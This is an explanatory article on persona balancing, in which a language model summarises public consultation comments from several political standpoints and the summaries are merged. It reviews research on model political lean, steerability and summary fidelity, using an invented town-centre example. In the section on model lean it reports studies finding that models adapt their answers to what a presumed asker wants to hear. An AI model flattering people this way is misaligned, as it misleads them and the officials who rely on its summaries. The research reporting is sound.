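# Political personas as a way to balance language-model summaries of public input

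## What persona balancing is and what it is meant to correct

Persona balancing is a way of summarising public comments with a language model. The operator asks the model for several summaries of the same comments, each from a different political standpoint, and then combines them. Using opposing standpoints, such as left and right or supporter and opponent, is meant to cancel out the slants that a single summary would have.

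Public input here means whatever people submit to a decision process, such as comments on a draft regulation, free-text answers in a survey, or statements typed into an online deliberation. Organisers use models to handle the volume, since an open consultation can bring in thousands of texts, while a citizens' assembly usually seats 50 to 200 people. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* that a model can cluster and summarise contributions that would otherwise occupy teams of trained facilitators. They also warn that these summaries often under-represent minority viewpoints, and an official who reads only the summary won't see what the model left out. At least seven US federal agencies already report using AI tools to support comment analysis, according to *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of 42.3 million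 comments on federal regulations.

### The procedure

A persona is a description of a person or group that the model receives together with an instruction to write as that person or group. It may be a bare label, such as "a conservative", or several sentences about what the person believes. A persona panel is a set of personas that all get the same task. The merge is the step that turns their several outputs into one text. The whole procedure has four steps:

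1. Choose the standpoints. The operator picks an axis and the positions on it: left and right, perhaps with a centre, or interest groups such as traders and residents.
2. Prompt the model once for each persona. The comments and the instruction stay the same and only the persona changes.
3. Collect the outputs, which may be summaries, lists of points or arguments.
4. Merge them, by pooling everything, weighting some outputs more than others, selecting among them, or handing them all back to a model with a request for a single text.

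If M(x) is the ordinary summary of the comments x, a panel of k personas produces the summaries M(x, a₁) to M(x, aₖ), and the merge combines them into one. Because the same model M writes all k summaries, merging them cannot cancel an error that M makes under every persona.

Spangher and colleagues ran these four steps, but had the model write comments rather than summarise them. They gave it a proposed federal rule and prompted it seven times, each time as a different kind of stakeholder. They then pooled the seven outputs with equal weight and compared them with the real comments. Equal weighting is the obvious default, but it means each persona counts for one seventh of the result, however many or few real commenters share its standpoint.

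### One hundred comments on a car-free town centre

An invented consultation makes the difficulties easier to see. A council proposes to close its town centre to cars and receives 100 comments.

| Position | Reason | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| For | Air quality | 35 |
| For | Safety | 15 |
| For, on a condition | Only if the council adds parking | 10 |
| Against | Loss of trade | 25 |
| Against | Access for disabled people | 10 |
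| Against | Personal liberty | 5 |

Sixty commenters favour the closure and 40 oppose it. But ten of the 60 want it only with new parking, so if the plan includes none, 50 commenters support it and 50 do not. A summary that omits this condition would show a clear majority when commenters are evenly split. The six reasons also don't divide neatly between left and right. People on either side could be concerned about disabled people's access or want more parking.

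A model that summarises these comments in one pass can go wrong in at least three ways. It can give the opponents a fifth of the space when they sent two fifths of the comments. It can leave out the five people who wrote about liberty. Or it can describe the disabled-access objection from ten people as a complaint about inconvenience. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025), a study of summarised parliamentary debates, treats omitting a speaker and distorting a speaker's position as separate kinds of bias. The distinction matters for any remedy, because a second summary from another standpoint may restore a missing point and still misreport it.

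### Which way the models lean

The case for using political standpoints in particular starts from how models answer political questions. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put 1,540 questions from a standing Pew survey panel to six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared the answers with those of real Democrats and Republicans. Every model's answers were closer to the Democrats' on 57 to 63 per cent of all the questions, and on 75 to 82 per cent of the 293 that divide the parties most. Results from two other standard questionnaires leaned the same way. The six models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may differ.

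Other methods give similar results. *PoliticsBench* (2026), which used role-play over several turns, placed seven of eight models significantly to the left. The eighth, Grok, averaged slightly right of centre, but not by a statistically significant amount. For Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans compared answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, and Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. The lab also found that a simple instruction to be neutral significantly reduced the perceived slant. A persona panel requires several model calls and a merge, so it ought to reduce slant more than that instruction does before anyone adopts it.

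The lean is much less fixed than the averages suggest. Törnberg and Schimmel repeated the 500 most partisan questions with an added line in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. The share of answers closer to the Democrats fell from 70–77 per cent to 14–43 per cent. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, the share rose only to 85–93 per cent. In a follow-up, Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models which answer an unidentified asker would want to hear, and the models chose the Democratic one 75 per cent of the time. They conclude that the usual tests partly measure how models adapt their answers to a presumed questioner.

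Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, report a compatible result using a different method. They gave the Political Compass questionnaire to eight open models of the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families in 14 languages, sampling 300 combinations of wording, answer format and other conditions. Most of the models leaned libertarian-left on average, but the measured position varied with the phrasing of the instruction, the language and the answer format. Changing the language often shifted the position by 0.5 to 0.8 points on a scale from −10 to +10, which moved the score without reversing the lean. They also caution that a model that appears centrist may be answering at random, since random answers also produce a score near the middle.

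One line about identity can change a model's answers a great deal, which is encouraging for persona balancing because the procedure depends on a similar effect. In Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, however, the line described the asker, not the writer. The results also mean that a model has no constant political lean for a panel of personas to offset. If an operator measures a model's politics with a questionnaire and designs a panel to cancel the result, the measurement comes from conditions that the consultation will not reproduce. The comments are full of cues about who is speaking, and neither experiment tested how those cues affect a summary.

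### From answers to summaries

A language model that shows a political lean when it answers questions may still summarise public comments without slant, because it works from the comments and isn't asked for its opinion. Evidence of slant therefore has to come from the summaries themselves.

Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2024), in *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation*, carried out an early test on nine variants of BART, T5 and GPT-2, all of them small and old by present standards. They built inputs of 20 political tweets in three mixtures: half left and half right, 75 per cent left, and 75 per cent right, with 100 inputs of each kind. A classifier labelled every sentence of the resulting summaries as left or right. Their measure of bias sets the two mixtures against each other:

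bias = ½ (left share of input − right share of input) − ½ (left share of summary − right share of summary)

Since the left and right shares add up to one, the formula reduces to the left share of the input minus the left share of the summary. Zero means the summary has kept the input's proportions, and a negative value means it contains too much from the left.

Most of the models did reasonably well with even or left-heavy input, but all nine failed with right-heavy input, scoring between −0.20 and −0.35. Left-leaning tweets made up 25 per cent of that input, while left-leaning sentences made up 45 to 60 per cent of the summaries. A general tendency to even out the two sides would not explain this, because summaries of left-heavy input kept most of its tilt, with the left's share at 63 to 79 per cent, against 75 per cent in the input. Further training on tweet summaries mostly increased the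 bias. After standard fine-tuning, BART Base's score on right-heavy input went from −0.23 to −0.46, which means that left-leaning sentences made up 71 per cent of the summary when left-leaning tweets were a quarter of the input.

The classifier labelled about 92 per cent of test tweets correctly. Errors at that rate would shift the measured balance of a faithful right-heavy summary by about four points, far less than the gaps Huang and colleagues found. However, they measured the classifier's accuracy on tweets, not on machine-written sentences.

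Later work on news gives less reason to expect a left slant. In *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), most models over-represented right-leaning content and under-represented the centre when they summarised balanced sets of articles. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports that summarising reduced slant more often than it increased it. Summaries were less slanted than the original for about 28 per cent of left-leaning articles and 33 per cent of right-leaning ones, and they were neutral for 95 per cent of neutral articles.

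Toning down language is welcome in news but can be a fault in a consultation summary. A resident who calls a street closure an attack on her freedom has taken a position, and a milder paraphrase misreports it. Some biases also have no obvious place on the left–right axis. For example, when Spangher and colleagues had models write comments, the comments from most models agreed most often with those from government or industry and least often with those from labour unions.

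*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) comes closest to the setting of a public consultation. It compared 18 models as summarisers of citizens' opinions. For two of its questions, one on tariffs and one on how AI changes people's lives, 1,000 people in the United States wrote their view and said whether they thought it differed from most other people's. The models summarised all 1,000 opinions. A scoring model, trained on human ratings, then scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary captured each individual opinion.

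Every model represented contributors who considered themselves in the minority less well than everyone else. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on AI, while randomly drawn groups differed by no more than 0.002. The overall averages of the best and worst of the 18 models differed by only 0.07, so on tariffs, whether a contributor felt outnumbered could matter as much as which model the organiser chose.

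The study also defined minorities without asking participants, by using software to find opinions that were unusual in meaning. For these minorities, the gap averaged 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI, and it appeared in most models but not all. The two kinds of minority overlapped by less than ten per cent. People who felt outnumbered often wrote hesitantly and made points that many others had made. Most people with rare opinions (one thought tariffs were good because they restart conversations about race) did not know their opinions were unusual.

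The scores need some caution, because the scoring model's ratings had only a moderate correlation with human ratings, about 0.48, though the next-best automatic judge reached just 0.20. Hesitant comments may also be harder to match with any summary, which would account for part of the gap. Even so, the gap ran in the same direction under both definitions, and it points to a fault that political personas do not obviously address, since a minority view need not belong to the left or the right. In the town-centre case, a right-wing persona might well bring back the five comments about liberty, but there is no reason to expect any standard political persona to bring back the views of the ten people who want parking.

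### Three targets for a balanced summary

Whether a panel has improved a summary depends on what the summary should look like, and "balanced" can mean at least three things.

Equal balance gives each political side the same space, whatever its share of the input. The simplest measure is the gap between the sides with the most and the least space:

gap = largest share of the summary − smallest share of the summary

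Proportional balance gives each view space in line with its share of the input. The measure is the distance between two sets of shares:

distance = ½ × the sum, over all sides or views, of |share of summary − share of input|

With only two sides, this is the measure of Huang and colleagues without its sign.

Coverage disregards space and asks which of the contributors' views appear at all. It needs a companion, validity, because a text that lists every conceivable argument would cover everything:

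coverage = contributors' views that appear in the summary ÷ all contributors' views

validity = views in the summary that some contributor holds ÷ all views in the summary

Spangher and colleagues call the same two ratios recall and precision. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, also distinguish covering the views people hold from matching how often people hold them. They treat steerability, a model's ability to follow an assigned standpoint, as a separate property. None of these properties can substitute for another; for example, a model may react strongly to a persona and still produce a stereotype.

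Fidelity is how closely a summary matches what contributors said, in content and in proportion. It includes distance, coverage and validity, but not the gap, because measuring the gap does not involve the input.

Suppose the council wants a 60-word summary, and that stating a reason intelligibly takes at least ten words. Here are three summaries it might get, with distance calculated separately over the two sides and over the six reasons.

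| Summary of 60 words | Gap | Distance, two sides | Distance, six reasons | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality 30 words, trade 30 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 2 of 6 |
| Air quality 36 words, trade 24 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 | 2 of 6 |
| Ten words for each of the six reasons | 0 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 6 of 6 |

The first summary meets equal balance and the second meets proportional balance between the sides. No summary can do both unless the input itself splits evenly. When supporters outnumber opponents 60 to 40, equal space gives each opponent one and a half times as many words as each supporter. At 95 to 5, each opponent would get nineteen times as many. Under Huang and colleagues' definition, a half-and-half summary of input that is 70 per cent left is unfair. In their results on right-heavy input, eight of the nine models gave the left between 45 and 54 per cent of the summary. The choice of standard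 matters here, because those eight would pass, or come close, if judged by equal balance instead.

The second summary also has a perfect score for balance between the sides, but it omits four of the six reasons. Wu and Bodhwani give a starker example with invented numbers, in which two groups of equal size choose an option with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and a model swaps the two probabilities. The overall shares match exactly, but the model is wrong about both groups. Common practice in comment analysis can fail in a similar way. According to *When Models Disagree* (2026), which analyses 1,260 comments on a US Department of Agriculture rule, current evaluation checks whether a model has correctly labelled the stance of a sample of comments, but not whether the variety of arguments has survived. A model could pass such a check by labelling all 100 town-centre comments correctly, then write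 a summary that mentions only air and trade.

Coverage and proportional balance are easier to reconcile, but the summary may have to be long. If a reason takes ten words to state and appears in 5 per cent of the comments, a strictly proportional summary must run to 200 words to include it: 70 for air quality, 30 for safety, 20 for parking, 50 for trade, 20 for access and 10 for liberty. The required length is the minimum number of words for a reason divided by the smallest share. For an argument that one commenter in a thousand makes, that is 10,000 words, which is too long for a useful summary.

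The third summary seems to reconcile coverage with equal balance only because each side happens to have three reasons. If all 40 opponents had written about trade, allotting ten words to each reason would have given the supporters 30 words and the opponents 10. Equal balance also depends on who defines the sides. If the conditional supporters count as a separate side, each of the three sides gets 20 words, and a commenter who wants parking gets five times as much space as one who supports the closure outright.

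Proportional balance suits an official who wants to know how the submissions divided. But submissions are a poor sample of the public, and organised campaigns can inflate their number. One US proceeding on internet regulation in 2017 drew 25 million comments, many of them from mass campaigns. Equal balance protects a small side from being swamped in this way, but it also promotes fringe views. Coverage best fits the legal duty in US rulemaking, because agencies must answer the significant comments and a significant point may come from a single person. However, unless the summary adds counts, readers can't tell whether a point came from one person or ten thousand.

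The simplest persona panel has one persona for each side and merges their outputs with equal weight, which pushes the summary towards equal balance whatever the comments contain. To reach proportional balance, the operator has to count the comments and weight the outputs accordingly, and personas do not supply the count. Personas can also add arguments of their own. Suppose the opponent persona objects that the closure will delay ambulances, which none of the 100 commenters mentioned. If the merged summary includes this objection along with all six reasons that residents gave, its coverage stays at 6 of 6 but its validity falls to 6 of 7. A councillor who has only the summary cannot tell which of the seven reasons the persona added.

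## How a persona prompt changes what the model writes

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token from all the text so far, and then picks one. A persona changes the text so far. It leaves the model's weights, the numbers set in training, exactly as they were. For comments x and persona a, the probability of a summary y with tokens y₁ to yₙ is

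P(y | a, x) = P(y₁ | a, x) × P(y₂ | a, x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | a, x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

A language model is conditioned on its prompt, which means the probability of each token it generates depends on the prompt as well as the text generated so far. A persona in the prompt can therefore affect the choice of topics, their order and the wording. If the prompt opens with "You own a shop in the town centre", a sentence about lost trade becomes more likely.

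However, a persona does not necessarily change any given factor, and an error that all the personas make is a shared bias. For example, a model that misreads the disabled-access objection as a complaint about inconvenience will probably make the same mistake whether prompted as a shopkeeper or as a cyclist, because neither description has anything to do with disabled access.

Suppose instead that omissions happen by chance, and that every summary has an 80 per cent chance of leaving out the parking condition, whatever the persona. Two independent summaries would both omit it only 64 per cent of the time, whether they came from two personas or from running the plain prompt twice. To find out what the personas contribute, an operator therefore has to compare the panel with an equal number of summaries written without them.

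### Four kinds of persona prompt

Persona prompts range from a couple of words to several paragraphs. Each of these invented examples would precede the instruction to summarise the comments.

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Party label | You are a Conservative voter. |
| Ideological description | You think people should run their own lives, taxes should be low and the council should leave local businesses alone. |
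| Demographic profile | You are a 58-year-old woman in a market town. You left school at 18, work part-time in a shop and drive to work. |
| Life story | You grew up above your parents' hardware shop, which closed after the bypass opened. Your brother uses a wheelchair, and you drive him to the market on Saturdays. You distrust grand plans, but you hate the traffic. |

When a prompt gives only a party label, the model fills in all the opinions from associations it learned in training. An ideological description supplies some of them, but two descriptions of equal length may address different issues. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) used a Democrat prompt that mentions social justice, environmental protection and government programmes for the disadvantaged, and a Republican prompt that mentions traditional values, individual liberty, free markets and limited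 government. On the town-centre plan, only the Democrat prompt gives the model a view on clean air.

An operator can build demographic profiles by drawing respondents from a national survey and turning each record into a description, so that the panel has the population's mix of ages, incomes and regions. These profiles include no opinions, so the model has to infer them. A life story adds experiences and mixed loyalties, and the operator can take these details from interviews or clusters of real comments. Researchers have tested such stories in studies of how partisans misperceive one another.

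Debevc and colleagues compared short persona labels with descriptions several sentences long. The longer descriptions pushed the larger models' answers further towards the economic extremes, but models with fewer than 8 billion parameters (weights) responded to both kinds alike.

Traits that don't state a political view may have little effect on a model's answers. In a small additional test by Törnberg and Schimmel, presenting the asker as a student, a retiree or an "ordinary American" moved answers by at most 0.035 on their scale, compared with 0.47 for a conservative Republican. If persona prompts work the same way, a panel that varies only in age and occupation could produce several nearly identical summaries.

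### How far the models move

The largest experiments use the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements, each with four possible answers from strong disagreement to strong agreement. It places the respondent on an economic axis from left (−10) to right (+10) and a social axis from libertarian (−10) to authoritarian (+10).

*Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Lunardi and colleagues, 2024) gave this test to four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered as 200,000 personas from PersonaHub, a collection of machine-written descriptions of people such as filmmakers and athletics coaches. The researchers then added "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" to every description and measured how far the average answer moved. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues,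 2025) extended the work to seven models, three of them with 70 billion parameters or more, and collected over 260 million answers.

Personas changed the models' answers even without an added political label. In the extended study, small models' answers covered 14 to 35 per cent of the political compass and large models' up to 49 per cent, though most stayed in the left-libertarian quarter. Business-related personas tended to fall further right than average and history-related ones further left. An operator who asks a model to write as "a trader" may therefore also change the political standpoint it writes from.

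The table gives the average shifts on the economic axis after the researchers added a label. A plus sign means a move to the right.

| Model | Right label, 2024 | Right label, 2025 | Left label, 2024 | Left label, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +1.18 | +1.42 | −2.18 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.19 | +4.52 | +0.16 | −0.74 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +2.29 | +1.59 | −0.15 | +2.83 |
| Zephyr 7B | +1.60 | +1.82 | −1.99 | +1.12 |
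| Llama 3.1 70B | – | +4.67 | – | −1.02 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | – | +5.20 | – | −0.90 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | – | +5.55 | – | −1.77 |

The right-authoritarian label always moved the models to the right. The left-libertarian label was unreliable in small models, and in the 2025 results it moved three of the four small models to the right. Qwen 2.5 7B ended up further right economically with the left label than with the right one. The three large models moved in the intended direction under both labels, but on the economic axis they moved an average of 5.1 points to the right and only 1.2 to the left. On the social axis they moved 7.0 points towards authoritarian positions and 2.0 towards libertarian ones. GPT-5.1 showed a similar imbalance in a check with 100 personas, which is too few to draw a firm conclusion about commercial models.

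Given the left label, Mistral and Zephyr moved left in the 2024 study but right in the 2025 study. The later study used cleaned-up persona descriptions, but it isn't clear whether this caused the reversal. Small changes in wording can matter, since rephrasing the prompt in the 2025 study moved Mistral's average social position by about 1.5 points. An operator can't assume that a label that worked in one prompt will work in another.

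### Two symmetrical prompts, two unequal standpoints

Persona balancing relies on opposite prompts producing standpoints on opposite sides of some middle. Let b be the model's position without a persona, and let the left and right personas shift it by s(L) and s(R), with leftward shifts negative. The midpoint of the pair is

midpoint = b + ½ (s(L) + s(R))

If the two prompts shift the model equally in opposite directions, the midpoint stays at b, the model's original lean. For example, a model that starts at −3 and moves four points each way has personas at −7 and +1, and their midpoint is still −3. To centre the pair on zero, the right persona would have to move the model six points further than the left persona does.

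It is therefore sometimes useful for personas to move a model further in one direction than the other. Debevc and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B started at −2.73 on the economic axis and moved to −7.42 with a Marxist persona and +6.94 with a laissez-faire persona. The rightward shift was about twice as large as the leftward one, which put the midpoint between the two persona scores close to the centre, at −0.24.

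Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, found the same geometry in seven commercial models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3. They wrote 12 personas of 70 to 250 words, with three strengths for each political direction, and used a 70-item questionnaire with scales from 0 to 100. The choice of persona explained about 88 per cent of the variation in economic answers and 93 per cent in social ones, while differences between models explained less than 3 per cent. The persona figures are high partly because the personas were designed to span the political range. Length alone had little effect in a check on one model, DeepSeek-Chat v3.1, where a long persona with no political content shifted answers by 4 points, compared with 38 for the most extreme political personas.

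The strongest economic-right persona moved the seven models by 52 points on average, and the strongest economic-left persona moved them by 38. The right persona had more room to move them because six of the seven started left of centre. On average, the models ended 8 points from the left end of the scale under the left persona and 11 points from the right end under the right persona, which puts the midpoint of the pair about two points left of centre. The midpoint of the social pair is further from centre, about five points towards the traditional side.

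These results are encouraging for persona balancing, but the midpoint of a questionnaire is different from the balance of opinion in a consultation where 60 people support a plan and 40 oppose it. The personas behind these midpoints are also extreme. The strongest left persona treats all wealth as structural theft, a view that few respondents to a council's parking consultation are likely to hold.

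Making a persona's wording stronger does not reliably move a model's answers further in the intended direction. Five of the seven models gave less left-wing economic answers under the most radical left persona than under the middle version. Using models from several companies may also add less variety than expected. Bućan and colleagues compared how the models' answers shifted on each question, and the average correlation between models rose from 0.34–0.46 with moderate personas to 0.66–0.81 with the most extreme ones.

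Adding a centrist persona may not fix an off-centre pair of personas. In Debevc and colleagues' tests, a centrist instruction cut Gemma 3 27B's "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" answers on economic items from 61 to 21 per cent. The share of left-leaning answers on those items fell only from 71 to 64 per cent, so the model mostly expressed the same lean in milder terms.

### People who do not fit their side

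A party label gives the model a set of opinions, but many people with that label hold only some of them. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) tests models on "incongruous" personas, which combine a group with an opinion that is rarer in that group, such as a liberal who favours more military spending. In US survey data, 44.5 per cent of self-described liberals and conservatives held at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side.

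The experiment created personas by combining six groups (liberals and conservatives, men and women, Black and white Americans) with 60 opinions from Pew surveys. Seven models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Llama 2, wrote 50 statements for each persona, about 105,000 in all. GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the assigned opinion or its opposite, and its judgements closely matched those of human raters on a sample of 1,200. The steerability score is the percentage of statements that supported the assigned opinion.

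| Topic | Opinion only | With a fitting group | With a clashing group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6 | 92.5 | 75.9 |
| Race | 89.3 | 89.1 | 81.2 |
| Gender | 83.8 | 82.8 | 78.1 |

Averaged over the three topics, models were 9.7 percentage points less steerable towards incongruous personas than towards congruous ones. In politics the gap was 16.6 points. Models sometimes wrote in favour of the group's stereotypical opinion even though the prompt explicitly assigned the opposite one. Compared with the "opinion only" column, adding a political label that fit the opinion raised steerability by less than a point, while adding one that clashed lowered it by almost 16. To represent a conservative who wants a car-free town centre, it may therefore be safer to describe the opinion and leave out the word "conservative".

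More recent models have a related weakness on questionnaires. Bućan and colleagues asked seven commercial models to adopt personas that were economically left-wing and socially traditional, or economically right-wing and socially progressive. All seven came an average of 6 to 13 points closer to the requested position when the combination was familiar (left-wing and progressive, or right-wing and traditional). Personas that specified only economics and the role of government also shifted answers about social tradition. Part of this may come from the questionnaire, because some of its items count towards more than one axis.

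When Debevc and colleagues gave models an authoritarian-left persona, an average of 74 per cent of economic answers moved left as requested, but only 48 per cent of social answers moved in the authoritarian direction, about what chance would produce. These averages exclude the smallest model. Refusals do not explain the failure, since a search for refusal phrases found them in only 0.04 per cent of the written explanations on social items. For example, Gemma 3 27B's response to "an eye for an eye" was disagreement, with an explanation that favoured rehabilitating offenders and dealing with the social conditions behind crime, which fits the left-wing half of the persona but not the authoritarian half.

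Training on human feedback uses raters' preferences to shape a model's answers. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, Llama-based models trained this way matched an assigned opinion more often than models trained only on example answers, but their statements were less varied. They matched the opinion 90.3 per cent of the time, compared with 81.1 per cent for the others. The gain was larger for opinions typical of liberals and women than for those typical of conservatives and men. On a measure of how much statements from the same prompt differed in meaning, the feedback-trained models scored 0.35 and 0.42, and the others 0.52 and 0.54. GPT-3.5 was the most steerable model and the least varied, at 0.19. The two groups of Llama models also differed in training data, so the training method may not be the only cause. Still, a persona that reliably opposes the town-centre plan may keep giving the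 same reason.

### Does a questionnaire predict a summary?

Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, whereas a summariser writes free text. A forced choice can exaggerate a persona's effect. In Bućan and colleagues' data, models chose the neutral option for 38 per cent of questions without a persona and for 2 per cent under the most radical left persona. In free text, models might have qualified some of their non-neutral answers.

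Liu and colleagues found that a model's multiple-choice survey answers poorly predicted which side it was easier to steer towards in written statements. The two sides matched 51.5 per cent of the time, barely more often than chance. This doesn't rule out the possibility that a persona which changes a model's survey answers also changes its writing, because the models answered the survey without a persona.

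Debevc and colleagues came closer to answering that question by having models write an explanation before choosing an option. When the text stated a clear position, the chosen option matched it 95 per cent of the time. But writing first could change the position. When Qwen models reasoned at length before answering, their economic scores averaged 1.9 points further left than in the direct test, although only 12 prompt configurations per model allowed an exact comparison.

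Summarising also differs from both tasks because the content comes from other people. Debevc and colleagues tested one such task, asking the model to judge whether a text was hate speech against a named group. Personas that had shifted questionnaire scores by several points had a modest effect here. The assigned ideology, the wording of the persona and the surrounding context each typically changed the estimated probability of hate speech by 0.02 to 0.14. A summariser has more freedom than a classifier because it also selects what to leave out, and neither a questionnaire nor a hate-speech label measures that selection.

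## Summarising the same comments from several political standpoints

An instruction to summarise comments "from the left" can mean reporting what left-leaning contributors said, or describing all the comments as a left-leaning reader would. Some researchers also give the model a persona with no politics, telling it that it is a fair summariser. These are three separate tasks, and evidence about one may not apply to another.

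| Task | The model receives | It returns | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side summary | The comments and the name of a side | What that side's contributors said | Crediting points to the wrong side, or missing some of the side's points |
| Partisan-reader summary | The comments and a partisan persona | Everyone's comments as that reader would describe them | Dropping or weakening unwelcome points, or adding the reader's own arguments |
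| Fair-summariser summary | The comments and an "unbiased" persona | One summary of everyone's comments | Keeping the model's usual slant in more neutral wording |

Only side summaries and partisan-reader summaries can make up a political panel, because a fair summariser has no opposite. Side summaries are easier to check, because an evaluator can read the comments to see whether, for example, supporters of the town-centre closure mentioned safety. The comments don't show how much weight a conservative reader would give to safety, so an evaluator can look for omissions and inventions in a partisan-reader summary but can't compare it with a correct version.

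To summarise each side's comments, the model must first sort the commenters by side. Supporters and opponents of the closure usually make their position clear, but to sort people into left and right, the model may have to guess their politics from two lines about parking.

### Reporting what each side said

*Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives* (Deas and McKeown, 2024) introduces PoliSum, a test of how well language models summarise each side's view of a political controversy. It covers 907 US controversies from The Flip Side, which collects passages by left- and right-leaning commentators and summarises each side's view in one sentence. A typical controversy has about ten passages, half from each side, which together are as long as a news article. The model receives the passages mixed together, without political labels, and writes one sentence for the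 left and another for the right. Deas and McKeown tested 11 models, from BART and T5 to GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all now old.

Six political science students rated a sample of 40 left and 40 right summaries, with two students rating each summary. They used a four-point scale to rate whether a summary had the right target, stance and strength of feeling, whether it conveyed how much the passages agreed, and whether the passages supported its reasoning.

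| Summaries by | Target | Stance | Strength | Agreement | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Flip Side's writers | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

GPT-4o scored higher than the human writers on every question, although the humans' sentences were only half as long and had little room for reasons. Reasoning scored lowest in every row, which is a concern for consultations because officials often know who is for and against a plan and need to learn why. Five of the six student raters described themselves as liberal to some degree and none as conservative, so the ratings don't show whether conservatives would accept the right-wing summaries.

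Deas and McKeown also used automatic scores, and concluded that every model struggled to stay faithful to the side it was summarising. One score, AlignScore, comes from a model that judges whether a source supports a text. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-4o averaged 41 for its left summaries and 52 for its right ones, while sentences copied straight from the passages scored about 97. However, individual scores could be badly wrong. Deas and McKeown found no noticeable errors in a pair of summaries by Llama 3.0 70B, yet the left one scored 0.8 and the right one 94.4. They suspect that the scoring models are politically biased, since the students' ratings of left and right summaries did not differ significantly. An operator who relied on such a score to check a panel could reject accurate summaries from one side.

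Deas and McKeown measured how much of each summary's wording came from each passage. T5, Flan-T5 and Mistral took about equally from left-leaning and right-leaning passages, whichever side the prompt named. BART always took more from the right-leaning passages. The largest models mostly drew on the side they were asked about, but still tended to rely on a few passages instead of combining them all. Every model took the most from whichever passage came first. The models also took less from passages with very many or very few emotionally charged words, and human writers did the same to a lesser extent.

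The order of the texts does not necessarily affect political balance. *When Bigger Isn't Better* varied whether a left, centre or right article came first, and none of its 195 statistical tests showed a significant effect on fairness. A summary may borrow heavily from the first text without changing the overall balance between sides. But a comment that is ninetieth in the file could still be underrepresented, so it makes sense to shuffle the comments and summarise them more than once.

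Sorting the texts by side beforehand helps some models much more than others. When Mistral received only the left-leaning passages, its AlignScore for left summaries rose from 30 to 52, while GPT-4o's rose only from 41 to 44. In a consultation, respondents could sort their own comments by ticking "support" or "oppose" on the form, which would take almost no extra work. But on the town-centre plan, the ten people who want more parking would probably tick "support", and the summary of supporters would still need to include the parking condition.

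### Choosing the best of several attempts

Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, tested which automatic scores can be trusted to judge summaries of one side's views. Five annotators marked the main points in 50 PoliSum documents. The researchers then built 370 summaries from known mixtures of these points and false ones, which they took from the opposing side or created by reversing a true point. They could therefore calculate each summary's actual coverage of the side's points and its validity, which they call "faithfulness".

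Two of the scores from the earlier PoliSum tests turned out to be nearly useless. BLEURT's correlation with true coverage was 0.09, and SummaC's with true validity was −0.02. GPT-4o's lead on BLEURT and the Vicuna models' lead on SummaC are therefore weak evidence of which model wrote the best summaries.

AlignScore did much better, with a correlation of 0.65 with true validity, and it picked the more valid of two summaries of the same document 77 per cent of the time. A language model's ratings had the highest correlations, about 0.71 for both coverage and validity, but they identified the more valid summary only 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Real errors may also be harder to detect than the ones in this test, because a reversed point is a cruder mistake than a slightly unfair paraphrase.

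Ri and colleagues then looked for ways to get better side summaries from a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The method they call reranking has three steps:

1. The model writes nine summaries from the same prompt.
2. A different model, Qwen 2.5 14B, rates each one for coverage and validity.
3. The summary with the highest rating becomes the output.

In an extended version, they also trained the Llama model on pairs of its own summaries to favour the kind that received higher ratings. Human annotators compared the points in the resulting summaries with those in the documents. The last three columns of the table give the average number of points per summary.

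| Method | Coverage | Validity | Points included | Points omitted | Unsupported points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.347 | 0.642 | 1.34 | 3.06 | 0.77 |
| Reranking | 0.410 | 0.673 | 1.54 | 2.88 | 0.74 |
| Reranking and training | 0.437 | 0.724 | 1.72 | 2.50 | 0.62 |

More elaborate prompting achieved less than reranking. When the model criticised and revised its own summary three times, it included 1.41 of the side's points on average, but unsupported points also rose slightly, to 0.79. In automatic tests with up to 18 rounds of revision, coverage improved but validity did not. This is probably because revising a summary tends to add material, whereas reranking can discard a bad summary. The gain from reranking also indicates that the small model could already write better summaries than it usually did.

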